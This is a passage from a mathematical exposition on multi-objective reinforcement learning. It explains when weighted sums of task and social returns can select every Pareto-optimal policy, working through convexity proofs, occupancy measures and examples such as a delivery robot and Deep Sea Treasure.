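for some a between 0 and 1. The same argument with the returns swapped shows that π also maximises T + bMS for some b between 0 and 1. A policy that maximises two scores maximises their sum:

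(1 + aM)T + (1 + bM)S

Both of these weights are positive, which completes the proof.

A designer who wants a considerate agent loses very little by excluding the points that are not properly efficient. On the disc, (1, 0) is the choice of an agent that will not give up even a small amount of task return for a benefit to others hundreds of times larger. Geoffrion argues more generally that such a solution looks undesirable unless the decision-maker already has enough of the other return. The point (0, 1) would be the choice of an agent that gives its task no weight, and no finite λ produces it.

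Positive weights can also select points arbitrarily close to the missing ones. Che and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that, in a convex set that is closed (includes its own boundary), every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that positive weights select. On the disc, the selected point moves towards (1, 0) as λ shrinks.

A single weight can fail to isolate a Pareto-optimal point when the set has a vertical edge with a curve starting smoothly from its top. For example, placing a rectangle under the upper half of the disc gives a right-hand edge that runs from (1, −1) up to (1, 0). At λ = 0 the Pareto-optimal point (1, 0) ties with every worse point on the edge, while any positive λ moves the agent past it onto the curve. Using a small positive λ to break the tie therefore loses about λ²/2 of task return, or 0.00005 at λ = 0.01. Che and colleagues avoid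 this loss by maximising in rounds. Each round chooses among the winners of the previous one, and every round but the last may use zero weights. They prove that in closed convex sets this procedure reaches all the Pareto-optimal points and no others.

If the achievable returns form a convex polygon, every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum with two positive weights. The right-hand end of the frontier is the corner with the highest task return. Moving from there to a corner with more social return loses some task return for each unit of social return gained. There are finitely many corners, so the smallest of these loss rates is above zero. If λ is positive but below that rate, the end corner scores higher than every other corner, and therefore higher than the rest of the polygon, because every other point is an average of corners. The same argument works at the other end. Each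 edge of the frontier slopes downwards, so its slope gives a pair of positive weights for which all points on that edge have the highest score.

For agents that may randomise, Qiu and colleagues conclude that positive weights yield exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, and that allowing zero weights yields exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones. For deterministic policies, positive weights yield only Pareto-optimal policies but may miss some of them.

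The definitions of "supported" can disagree about points like (1, 0) on the disc, which are supported only if zero weights are allowed. *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Könen and Stiglmayr, 2025) aims to resolve these inconsistencies. For combinatorial problems with two objectives, such as choosing the best set of links in a network, the definitions all agree, according to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026).

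### Raising λ

A designer who turns λ up expects the agent to treat others better, and may worry about exceptions on an irregular achievable set. There are none. Let π₁ be a best policy at λ₁ and π₂ a best policy at a higher weight λ₂. Each scores at least as high as the other at its own weight:

T(π₁) + λ₁S(π₁) ≥ T(π₂) + λ₁S(π₂)

T(π₂) + λ₂S(π₂) ≥ T(π₁) + λ₂S(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves

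(λ₂ − λ₁)(S(π₂) − S(π₁)) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, S(π₂) is at least S(π₁). The first line then gives T(π₁) − T(π₂) ≥ λ₁(S(π₂) − S(π₁)), and the right side is at least zero. So raising λ never lowers the social return or raises the task return, however the agent breaks ties. *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2024) proves the same fact for minimisation, with no assumption about the set of options.

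The result concerns the total S, so a person whose welfare counts towards S can still lose. Suppose S is the sum of Ann's and Ben's returns. One policy has a task return of 10 and gives Ann 5 and Ben 0, while another has a task return of 8 and gives Ann 0 and Ben 10. The agent switches from the first policy to the second once λ passes 0.4, which raises S from 5 to 10 but reduces Ann's return from 5 to 0.

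Trained agents also rarely find the exact maximum. If each agent's score may be up to ε below the best possible, the same addition gives

S(π₂) ≥ S(π₁) − 2ε/(λ₂ − λ₁)

With ε = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 2 can lower the social return by at most 0.2, but raising it from 1 to 1.1 could lower it by as much as 2. An experiment that compares closely spaced weights may therefore show the social return falling as λ rises, even though the theorem is correct.

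### λ as an exchange rate

If the agent gives up λ units of task return and gains one unit of social return, its score stays the same. So λ is the highest price, in task return, that the agent will pay for one more unit of social return. It is also the slope of the lines of equal score if we measure how much task return falls for each unit of social return gained. (With task return on the horizontal axis, the line drops by 1/λ for each unit to the right.)

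On a smooth frontier, the agent stops where the frontier has the same slope as these lines, because anywhere else it could raise its score by moving a little way along the frontier. At the point (0.8, 0.6) on the disc, the slope is 0.6/0.8, so an agent with λ = 0.75 stops there.

In moving from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the agent gave up 0.2 units of task return for 0.6 units of social return, an average of about 0.33 per unit. The rate rose from near zero at the start and reached 0.75 only at the end. Going on to (0, 1) would have meant giving up another 0.8 units of task return for 0.4 units of social return, or 2 per unit, which is more than the agent will accept.

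The delivery robot cannot move in small steps, so it compares λ with the price of a whole change of route. Switching from the short route to the middle one costs 3 units of task return for 7 of social return. Switching from the middle route to the long one costs 7 for 3. We get the same threshold weights by setting the scores equal:

short and middle: 10 = 7 + 7λ, so λ = 3/7, or about 0.43

middle and long: 7 + 7λ = 10λ, so λ = 7/3, or about 2.33

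| λ | Short | Middle | Long | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.4 | 2 | Short |
| 3/7 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 | Short or middle |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | Middle |
| 7/3 | 10 | 23.3 | 23.3 | Middle or long |
| 3 | 10 | 28 | 30 | Long |

The middle route has the highest weighted sum for every λ between 3/7 and 7/3. With weights that add up to 1, this range is 0.3 < w < 0.7. The short and long routes tie at λ = 1, but the middle route scores higher than both there.

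### Optimal for some weight, or returned by it

The supporting-line theorem proves only that some weight makes a given point on the frontier optimal. An agent with this weight may still end up at a different point, because other outcomes may lie on the same line and share the top score. At λ = 1 the agent will take the middle route, since nothing else scores as high.

Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, give a simple case in which a point is optimal at some weight, but maximising at that weight need not select it. The frontier is the straight segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the two returns always add up to 1. An agent maximising the weighted sum chooses (1, 0) when λ is below 1 and (0, 1) when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every point on the segment scores 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even split (0.5,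 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1).

Few weights produce such ties. Fornasier and colleagues prove that, for all but at most countably many values of λ, all the best policies have the same pair of returns. The members of a countable set can be put in a list, so a weight drawn at random from a continuous range almost never belongs to one. The proof uses the result that the social return never falls as λ rises. If two outcomes with different social returns tie at some weight, the social return must jump by at least the difference between them as λ passes that weight, and a quantity that never falls can make only countably many jumps. The delivery robot has two such weights, 3/7 and 7/3. At any other weight the pair of returns is unique, although several policies may produce it, for instance if two streets are both worth (7, 7).

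Even so, most of the frontier can be optimal only at a single exceptional weight. On the straight segment, points other than the two ends are optimal only at λ = 1, which is also the only weight with a tie. Klemenc and Scagliotti note that missing this weight may matter in computation. A designer who wants the even split and sets λ to exactly 1 still needs another rule to make the agent choose that split.

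## When an agent's achievable set is convex

If the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum. The set is always convex if the agent can toss one coin before it starts. If it follows one policy on heads and another on tails, its expected returns are a weighted average of the two policies' returns, and changing the coin's bias gives any point on the segment between them. Researchers call this a mixture. Most learning algorithms, however, look for a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. Under a stationary policy that randomises, the agent makes a new random choice each time it visits a state, so its expected returns can be very different from those of a mixture.

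At each step, a noisy packing robot either packs a box, which earns 1 unit of task reward, or switches itself off for good. From the step at which it switches off, the neighbours' quiet earns 1 unit of social reward per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted task and social returns are (10, 0) if the robot packs forever and (0, 10) if it switches off at once. Tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose between these two policies gives expected returns of (5, 5). Tossing the coin at every step gives about (0.91, 9.09), because the robot usually switches off within a few steps. So averaging the action probabilities of two policies is not the same as averaging their returns, and it isn't obvious that any stationary policy achieves (5, 5).

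### From probabilities to visit counts

The standard way to settle this, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out in full, is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

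Every such visit earns the same expected rewards, which we can write as r(s, a) for the task and q(s, a) for others. The two returns are therefore

T = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

S = Σ μ(s, a) · q(s, a)

with both sums running over all states and actions. Both returns are linear in μ. They are not linear in the action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of the choices made on the way there.

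An arbitrary list of non-negative numbers won't do as an occupancy measure, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a)

The left side counts visits to s′. On the right, p₀(s′) is the probability of starting there, and the sum counts arrivals from all states and actions, discounted by one step. Adding these equations over all states shows that the visits always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the packing robot.

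These flow constraints are also sufficient. Given any non-negative μ that satisfies them, let the agent choose its actions in proportion to the counts:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

If the sum in the denominator is zero, the agent never visits s and may do anything there. To check that π produces μ, let m(s) be the total count that μ assigns to state s. By the flow constraints, m(s′) equals p₀(s′) plus γ times the arrivals under π. The true visit counts of π satisfy the same equations. Subtracting the two sets of equations shows that the difference between the counts equals γ times that difference after one step under π. A step can move the difference between states but cannot increase its total size, so its total size is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the difference is zero.

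For the packing robot, an outcome of (5, 5) requires a count of 5 for packing. The flow constraint for the running state is

5 + μ(running, switch off) = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

so the count for switching off is 0.5, and the robot should switch off with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step. This stationary policy is worth exactly (5, 5).

The flow constraints are linear, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures that satisfy them also satisfies them. The set of all occupancy measures is bounded and defined by finitely many linear constraints, so it is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The formulas for T and S map this polytope linearly into the plane, so the achievable set is a convex polygon. Grand-Clément notes that the corners of the polytope belong to deterministic policies. Each corner of the polygon is the image of at least one corner of the polytope, so a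 deterministic policy can reach it.

Allowing policies to depend on history does not enlarge the achievable set either. A history-dependent policy still has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, so some stationary policy has the same two returns.

Qiu and colleagues found the polygon in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the policy may depend on the step as well as the state. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the set of achievable returns in such tasks remains a convex polytope if the designer allows only policies that satisfy finitely many linear safety constraints.

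### Two states worked through

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states and two actions, and whatever the agent does, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to the other state with probability 1/2. The discount factor is 0.5. Taking their first objective as the task and their second as the social reward, each step earns:

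| | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| State s₀ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| State s₁ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Suppose the agent starts in s₀. The visits total 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the flow constraint for s₀ gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 of them to s₀, which leaves 0.5 for s₁. Both returns are therefore 1.5 times the average reward in s₀ plus 0.5 times the average reward in s₁. The four deterministic policies are worth:

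| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Task return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₀ | 12.5 | 2 |
| a₀ | a₀ | 6.5 | 8 |
| a₀ | a₁ | 4 | 8.5 |
| a₁ | a₁ | 10 | 2.5 |

No deterministic policy dominates the last one, because the first has less social return and the other two have less task return. But for every value of λ, the last policy's weighted sum is at least 2 below the best. So if the agent is restricted to deterministic policies, it has a Pareto-optimal outcome that cannot be reached with any weight.

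If the agent may randomise, (10, 2.5) is no longer Pareto-optimal. If the agent always takes a₀ in s₁ and takes a₀ in s₀ with probability p, its returns are (12.5 − 6p, 2 + 6p). Setting p = 5/12 gives (10, 4.5), which has the same task return and 2 more units of social return. The full achievable set is a parallelogram with the returns of the four policies at its corners, and (10, 2.5) is the only corner not on the Pareto frontier.

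The Pareto frontier has two edges, one from (12.5, 2) to (6.5, 8) and one from (6.5, 8) to (4, 8.5). Each additional unit of social return reduces task return by 1 unit on the first edge and by 5 units on the second. The threshold weights are therefore λ = 1 and λ = 5.

### The belief that these sets are irregular

Lu and colleagues write that researchers had assumed for more than a decade that the outcomes of stationary policies form irregular shapes. They trace this assumption to several works, including surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues, and call it the key reason for thinking that weighted sums cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy.

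The set is convex for any starting state or probability distribution over starting states (their Proposition 3). Every Pareto-optimal stationary policy therefore maximises some weighted sum, by the general theorem about convex sets (their Proposition 4).

Their main proof shows, without using occupancy measures, that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, including negative ones, small changes to its action probabilities can move its returns in any direction. A series of such changes can therefore move the returns along the straight segment from one such policy's outcome to another's. This usually means changing the action probabilities in several states at once. In the two-state example, a policy that picks every action with probability 1/2 has returns of (8.25, 5.25) from s₀. Raising the probability of a₀ in s₀ to 5/8 changes the returns by (−0.75, +0.75). Making a₀ certain in s₁ changes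 them by (+1.25, −0.25). Each change alone raises one return and lowers the other, but together they add 0.5 to both.

The theorem had precedents. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues give a second, much shorter proof from the convexity of occupancy measures, which Kallenberg had proved in 1983. They also credit Feinberg and Shwartz with a 1995 convexity result for policies that may change over time, and Vamplew and co-authors with similar results for mixtures in 2008 and 2009. Lu and colleagues added a clear statement for stationary stochastic policies, the kind that modern algorithms usually train.

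The old belief still holds for agents that never randomise, and Lu and colleagues observe that most algorithms tend towards deterministic policies. An experimenter who varied λ and found only a few isolated outcomes could easily have blamed the shape of the set.

### What the result depends on

For finitely many states and actions, the argument so far relies on five conditions:

- The agent may randomise, either at each step or once at the start.
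- The starting state, or the probability distribution it comes from, is fixed.
- Everyone else follows a fixed policy.
- Both returns use the same discount factor.
- The social return adds up over steps, and each step's contribution depends only on the state, the action and the next state.

The corner at (10, 2.5) shows why the first condition matters. In practice, the agent must also be able to represent the stochastic policies it needs, and a limited neural network may be unable to do so.

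The starting distribution enters the flow constraints as p₀. Lu and colleagues show the problem with comparing policies from every starting state at once instead. The policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 has returns of (8.25, 5.25) from s₀ and (12.75, 3.75) from s₁. No other policy is at least as good on all four numbers. For instance, the policy that improves on this from s₀, with (8.75, 5.75), yields (16.25, 3.25) from s₁, where the social return is lower. A designer who refuses any loss from either start would therefore call the 1/2 policy Pareto-optimal, although no single λ selects it.

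This difficulty comes from the stricter standard of comparison. Lu and colleagues prove that if every state is reachable from every other, a policy that is Pareto-optimal from one starting state is Pareto-optimal from all of them. Under the same condition, the two standards converge as γ approaches 1.

The third condition is that the transition probabilities are fixed. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route, worth (10, 0), with probability p and the long route, worth (0, 10), otherwise. Its outcome is (10p, 10(1 − p)). Now suppose the company publishes p, and parents keep their children away from the playground whenever p is above 1/2, so nobody benefits when the robot takes the long route. The robot can still achieve (5, 5) and (10, 0), but p = 0.75 now gives (7.5, 0) instead of their midpoint, (7.5, 2.5). The set is no longer convex because the robot can't achieve that midpoint.

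The theorem does not apply here because the parents respond to the policy itself. If they instead responded by a fixed rule to what they had seen the robot do, the designer could include those observations in the state, and the theorem would apply.

### Which social terms add up

Most of the social measures from the considerate agents and the side-effect penalties meet the last condition, including several that don't look linear.

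| Social term | What it depends on | Does it add up over steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Average, worst case or worst-off agent, judged in the final state | The final state | Yes |
| Losses only | The final state and the starting state | Yes, if the start is fixed or the state records it |
| Other agents' rewards at every step | State, action and next state | Yes |
| Deviation from doing nothing for one step | State, action and next state | Yes |
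| Deviation from doing nothing all along | The history | Only with a larger state |
| Lowest expected return of any person | The whole policy | No |

The worst-case term takes a minimum over possible value functions, but separately for each final state. This gives each final state a fixed number, like any other reward, so the expected total of these numbers is linear in μ.

A minimum over expected returns cannot, in general, be written as a reward. Suppose route A gives a return of 10 to the task, 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben, while route B gives 0 to the task, 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben. On each route either Ann or Ben gets 0, so a minimum taken within each outcome is always 0. But if the robot chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin, Ann and Ben each have an expected return of 5, so the minimum of their expected returns is 5. No reward attached to the routes can reproduce this, because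 if each route has a reward of 0, the coin toss has an expected reward of 0 too. For any λ above 1, only the coin toss maximises the task return plus λ times the minimum expected return, so an algorithm that searches only deterministic policies cannot find the optimum.

The robot's outcomes now run from (0, 0) up to (5, 5) and down to (10, 0), which is not a convex set. Weights still reach the whole frontier here, because when a score is a minimum, an average of two policies never scores worse than the average of their scores. With other functions, weights can miss part of the frontier. If an expected social return of s counts as s²/10, an even split between the outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores only (5, 2.5). This outcome is Pareto-optimal, but no weight selects it because it lies below the line between the two extremes.

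Under the baseline of never acting, which Krakovna and colleagues rejected, the same real state can earn different penalties at different times. The designer can fix this by defining each state as a pair of the real world and the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The achievable set is then convex again for policies that can see both, but this may square the number of states. The one-step baseline that Krakovna and colleagues preferred avoids the problem because its penalty depends only on the latest transition.

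### When the two returns discount differently

If both returns have the same discount factor, the combined reward r + λq defines an ordinary single-reward problem, so some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. But a designer might want the task done soon and still care about harm to others in the distant future, which calls for two discount factors. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proves that there may then be no optimal stationary deterministic policy, even if both parties receive identical rewards.

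In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel together. As it stands, it earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year they can renovate instead, which costs each of them $1 million that year and brings each of them $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. An agent runs the hotel to maximise the sum of their payoffs, a weighted sum with λ = 1. Their payoff formula gives, in millions of dollars:

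| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years. A stationary policy can't do this, because the hotel looks the same each year until the renovation. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year gives a total of 13.67, which is higher than either deterministic stationary policy gives. But waiting one year gives Bob the same payoff and Alice more.

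This happens because the effective weight changes over time. Discounting multiplies Alice's reward by 2/3 each year and Bob's by 1/3, so the weight on hers relative to his doubles every year. More generally, if the social return has discount factor γ_S and the task return has γ_T, a weight that starts at λ becomes λ(γ_S/γ_T)ᵗ after t steps. If the social return has the higher discount factor, an agent with a small λ therefore starts out nearly selfish and eventually puts others first.

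Mixtures still make the set of all achievable outcomes convex, but stationary policies no longer achieve every outcome in it. In the hotel example, they trace a curve from (9, 4.5) to (11, 2) and cannot achieve the outcomes on the straight segment between its endpoints.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs no randomness and depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. After finitely many steps, this policy can settle on what is best for the most patient party, using the others' interests to break ties. Their algorithm finds such a policy in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. Requiring a stationary policy makes the result worse and the problem harder. Deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. These results hold for any λ, because the designer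 can build the weight into the rewards.

The considerate agents of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this difficulty even if the people they consider have their own discount factors. Those factors affect only the value each final state has for others, which the learner receives once, as a fixed reward.

### Long-run averages and continuous control

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues set γ = 1 in their experiments, so the visit counts are finite only if the agent eventually finishes. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers models in which the process always ends up in a final set of states. In such models, the occupancy measures again form a convex set, and mixtures of finitely many deterministic policies are sufficient.

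Other agents never finish, and a designer may care about their average reward per step. The packing robot shows that convexity can then fail for stationary policies. If the robot packs forever, its average is (1, 0). If it has any fixed positive chance of switching off at each step, it eventually switches off and stays off, so its average is (0, 1). Stationary policies therefore achieve only these two averages and none of the points between them.

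Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, exclude such cases by assuming that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, whatever state it starts in. The achievable set is then a convex polytope again. Neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures belong to deterministic policies that differ in one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Luo and Pappas give a formula for the probability, which depends on how often each of the two policies visits the state. Even without their assumption, the occupancy measures of all policies, including mixtures, are the weighted averages of the deterministic ones, so the packing robot can still achieve (1/2, 1/2) with one coin toss at the start.

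One application is a sensor that must keep a remote receiver up to date without transmitting too often. At each corner of the frontier, the sensor transmits once the last successful update is a certain number of steps old. In one setting, the same number of steps was best for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1.

Convexity can also let weighted sums reach the whole Pareto frontier when states and actions are continuous. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and every cost is quadratic. *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization* (Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair, 2024) restates the classical result that, among linear controllers that keep this system stable, a controller is Pareto-optimal if and only if it minimises some weighted sum of the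 costs.

These controllers never randomise, and a one-step problem shows why they don't need to. Suppose the agent picks a number u, with task cost (u − 1)² and social cost u². Choosing between u = 0 and u = 1 by coin toss gives an expected value of 1/2 for each cost, while u = 1/2 gives 1/4 for each. Minimising the task cost plus λ times the social cost gives u = 1/(1 + λ), so each weight λ gives a different compromise.

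Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that the full regulator's costs vary just as smoothly with its weights. A small change in the weights changes each cost by at most a constant times the size of that change, although the constant grows as the system approaches instability. A fine enough grid of weights therefore approximates the whole frontier, even with small errors in the estimated dynamics. No such guarantee holds for a polygon. In the two-state example, moving λ from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts the task return from 12.5 to 6.5.

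## Trade-offs that no weight can find

Suppose the middle route in the delivery example is worth (4, 4) instead of (7, 7), while the short and long routes are still worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). The robot must still commit to a single route. All three routes remain Pareto-optimal. A designer might well want the middle route, because it is the only one that both earns something for the delivery and spares the children some disturbance.

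No λ makes the robot take the middle route. The short, middle and long routes score 10, 4 + 4λ and 10λ. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the better of the short and long routes scores at least 5 + 5λ, which is always more than 4 + 4λ. The middle route comes closest at λ = 1, where it scores 8 and the other two score 10.

In the drawing, the old middle route lay beyond the straight line between the short and long routes, so the frontier bulged outwards. The new middle route lies on the near side of that line, so the frontier bends inwards. A line of equal score through (4, 4) has the short route, the long route or both on its far side, whatever slope we choose.

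If the middle route is worth (m, m), it has the highest score for λ between (10 − m)/m and m/(10 − m). That range runs from 3/7 to 7/3 at m = 7 and from 2/3 to 3/2 at m = 6. At m = 5 it shrinks to the single value λ = 1, where all three routes tie, and below 5 no λ gives the middle route the highest score. A small error in measuring the returns can therefore make a route impossible to select with any weight.

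*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) gives a short proof of the general fact using the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the achievable outcomes. Every point of the hull is a mixture of achievable outcomes. A mixture's weighted sum is the average of its parts' weighted sums, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The highest weighted sum is therefore the same over the hull as over the achievable set. An outcome below the hull's frontier has a lower weighted sum than some point of the hull at every weight, so no weight selects it. The paper studies how to schedule computing work for drones, where all-or-nothing choices about where to run each job help make the achievable set non-convex.

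Such gaps can arise when the agent cannot randomise, when its model is too small to serve every objective, or when the designer cares about each run and not only the average.

### Agents that never randomise

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that weighted sums have fundamental limits for finding Pareto-optimal policies, and that learning systems should instead produce a set of policies approximating the whole frontier. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, restate the limit more specifically, saying that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie where the frontier bends inwards. The outcome (10, 2.5) in the two-state example lay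 in such a region, and randomising filled the gap.

The standard test is Deep Sea Treasure, a gridworld that Vamplew and co-authors also designed. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) sets out its rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 squares, 60 of which it can enter, and moves one square at a time. The environment is deterministic, and each step takes 1 unit of time. The run ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. Cassimon and colleagues prove that bumping into walls or running out of time is never Pareto-optimal, which leaves the shortest path to each treasure.

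The second objective here is time, which we can treat as a social return by supposing that the engine disturbs somebody by 1 unit at every step. The weighted sum is then the treasure minus λ times the number of steps. The table uses the original treasure values listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its last column shows how much treasure an outcome would need to lie on the straight line between the nearest and the farthest treasure.

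| Steps | Treasure | Treasure needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

All eight outcomes in between fall well short of the line, so only the two extremes are supported. The threshold weight is 123/18, or about 6.83. The submarine goes all the way to the treasure of 124 when the weight is below this threshold, and takes the treasure of 1 next to the start when the weight is above it.

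The treasures of 16 and 50 both stick out beyond the straight line between their immediate neighbours, so this frontier does not bend inwards everywhere, although *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) describes it as entirely concave. Still, no weight selects either treasure, because a weighted sum compares each outcome with all the others, including the distant extremes.

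Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) trained a learner with ten evenly spaced pairs of weights. After 200 rounds, it had found only the two extreme policies. Their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score, and one version found all ten undominated policies.

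Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the test with current software, careful tuning, 11 pairs of weights and ten trials of each method. The weighted sum again ended with the two extremes, while Pareto Q-learning found nine outcomes. Those nine are the whole frontier under the paper's discount factor of 0.9, although Shah and Jeewa count the treasure of 24 as a miss. That treasure takes 13 steps to reach and is worth 24 × 0.9¹² = 6.78 after discounting. The treasure of 16 dominates it, because it takes only 9 steps and is worth 16 × 0.9⁸ = 6.89.

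Their results also show how easily an experimenter could overlook the gap. A common measure of success is hypervolume, the area of outcomes that the discovered policies dominate, measured from a poor reference point. The two extremes alone achieved 97% of the full frontier's hypervolume, although every compromise was missing.

Deep Sea Treasure is an extreme case by design. Cassimon and colleagues note that other researchers have changed the treasure values to make the frontier convex. That version has the same map and paths, but weights can in principle find every solution. Even with the original treasures, the frontier's shape depends on how the designer scores them. If the submarine earns the logarithm of the treasure's value, the treasures of 16 and 50 each become optimal for a range of weights.

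In a second environment with three objectives and an unknown frontier, Shah and Jeewa's weighted sum produced 12 distinct solutions from 64 weight settings, more than the non-linear rule they compared it with. The benchmark shows that a weighted sum can miss nearly every trade-off between the extremes, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Models too small to serve every objective

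A gap can also come from the model that carries out the task. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied this in linear networks. A shared layer compresses the input into q numbers, which the network uses to make a separate prediction for each of k tasks. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' squared errors. Hu and colleagues assume that no task's ideal prediction is a combination of the others'.

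If q is at least k, all tasks can reach their lowest possible error at the same time. The frontier is then a single point, and any positive weights reach it. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for space in the shared layer. Hu and colleagues analyze the two ends of this range, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

At q = 1, the network keeps one number, and each task's performance depends on the squared correlation between that number and the task's ideal prediction. Squaring removes the sign, so the achievable set consists of several curved surfaces that meet in creases. Where a crease forms a valley on the frontier, the outcomes at the bottom, which tend to be the balanced ones, are Pareto-optimal but unsupported.

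Hu and colleagues prove that weights reach the whole frontier if the signs of some of the ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively correlated. They also prove that this condition is necessary under mild assumptions about the frontier's shape. When q = k − 1, the same condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between the ideal predictions. If the ideal predictions point in random directions, the probability of meeting the condition in its first form shrinks roughly like 2^(−k²).

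Both conditions always hold for two tasks, since reversing one sign is enough to satisfy them. In this model, a single weight between two losses can therefore find every Pareto-optimal trade-off. Weights can miss some trade-offs once there are three losses, for instance when an agent has a task and affects two people who each have their own coefficient.

Enlarging the network can make this problem worse before making it better. For example, suppose there are three tasks whose ideal predictions all have the same size, and each pair has a correlation of 0.4.

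- With q = 1, no correlation is negative, so weights reach the whole frontier.
- With q = 2, the network must discard one direction. It can spread the damage evenly, so that each task loses 21.6% of its signal. It can also make two tasks lose 30% each and spare the third. There are three ways to do the latter, and their average loss is 20% per task. Whatever the weights, at least one of the three therefore scores better than the even split, so no weights select it.
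- With q = 3, no task loses anything.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on data from a robot arm, using three prediction tasks that fail the sign condition and a network with q = 1. They trained 100,000 models with random weights. The results clustered near the corners of the frontier, where one task does well, and along parts of its edges, leaving a large area in the middle empty. Two specialised training methods reached balanced solutions in that area. The paper's other remedy is to pick one of two trained networks at random for each input, which makes the achievable set convex.

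It is unclear how far this carries over to modern networks, because the proofs cover only linear models with shared inputs, at the two extreme widths. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialised methods, and call for a theory that explains this. Extra capacity also removes only conflicts caused by too little capacity. A bigger network can fit every prediction task at once, but it cannot raise the value of a delivery route from (4, 4) to (7, 7).

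### Caring about each run

So far, both returns have been averages over many possible runs. Now let t and s be the task and social totals in one particular run, and let u be a utility function, a rule that says how good each pair of totals is. There are two ways to judge a policy:

- average-run criterion: u(E[t], E[s])
- single-run criterion: E[u(t, s)]

The scalarised expected returns method averages the totals across runs and then scores the average, while the expected scalarised returns method scores each run and then averages the scores.

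Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day makes up for a late one on another, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Cassimon and colleagues place traffic light control in the first group because the same policy runs repeatedly. Ding and colleagues place medical treatment in the second because patients care about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

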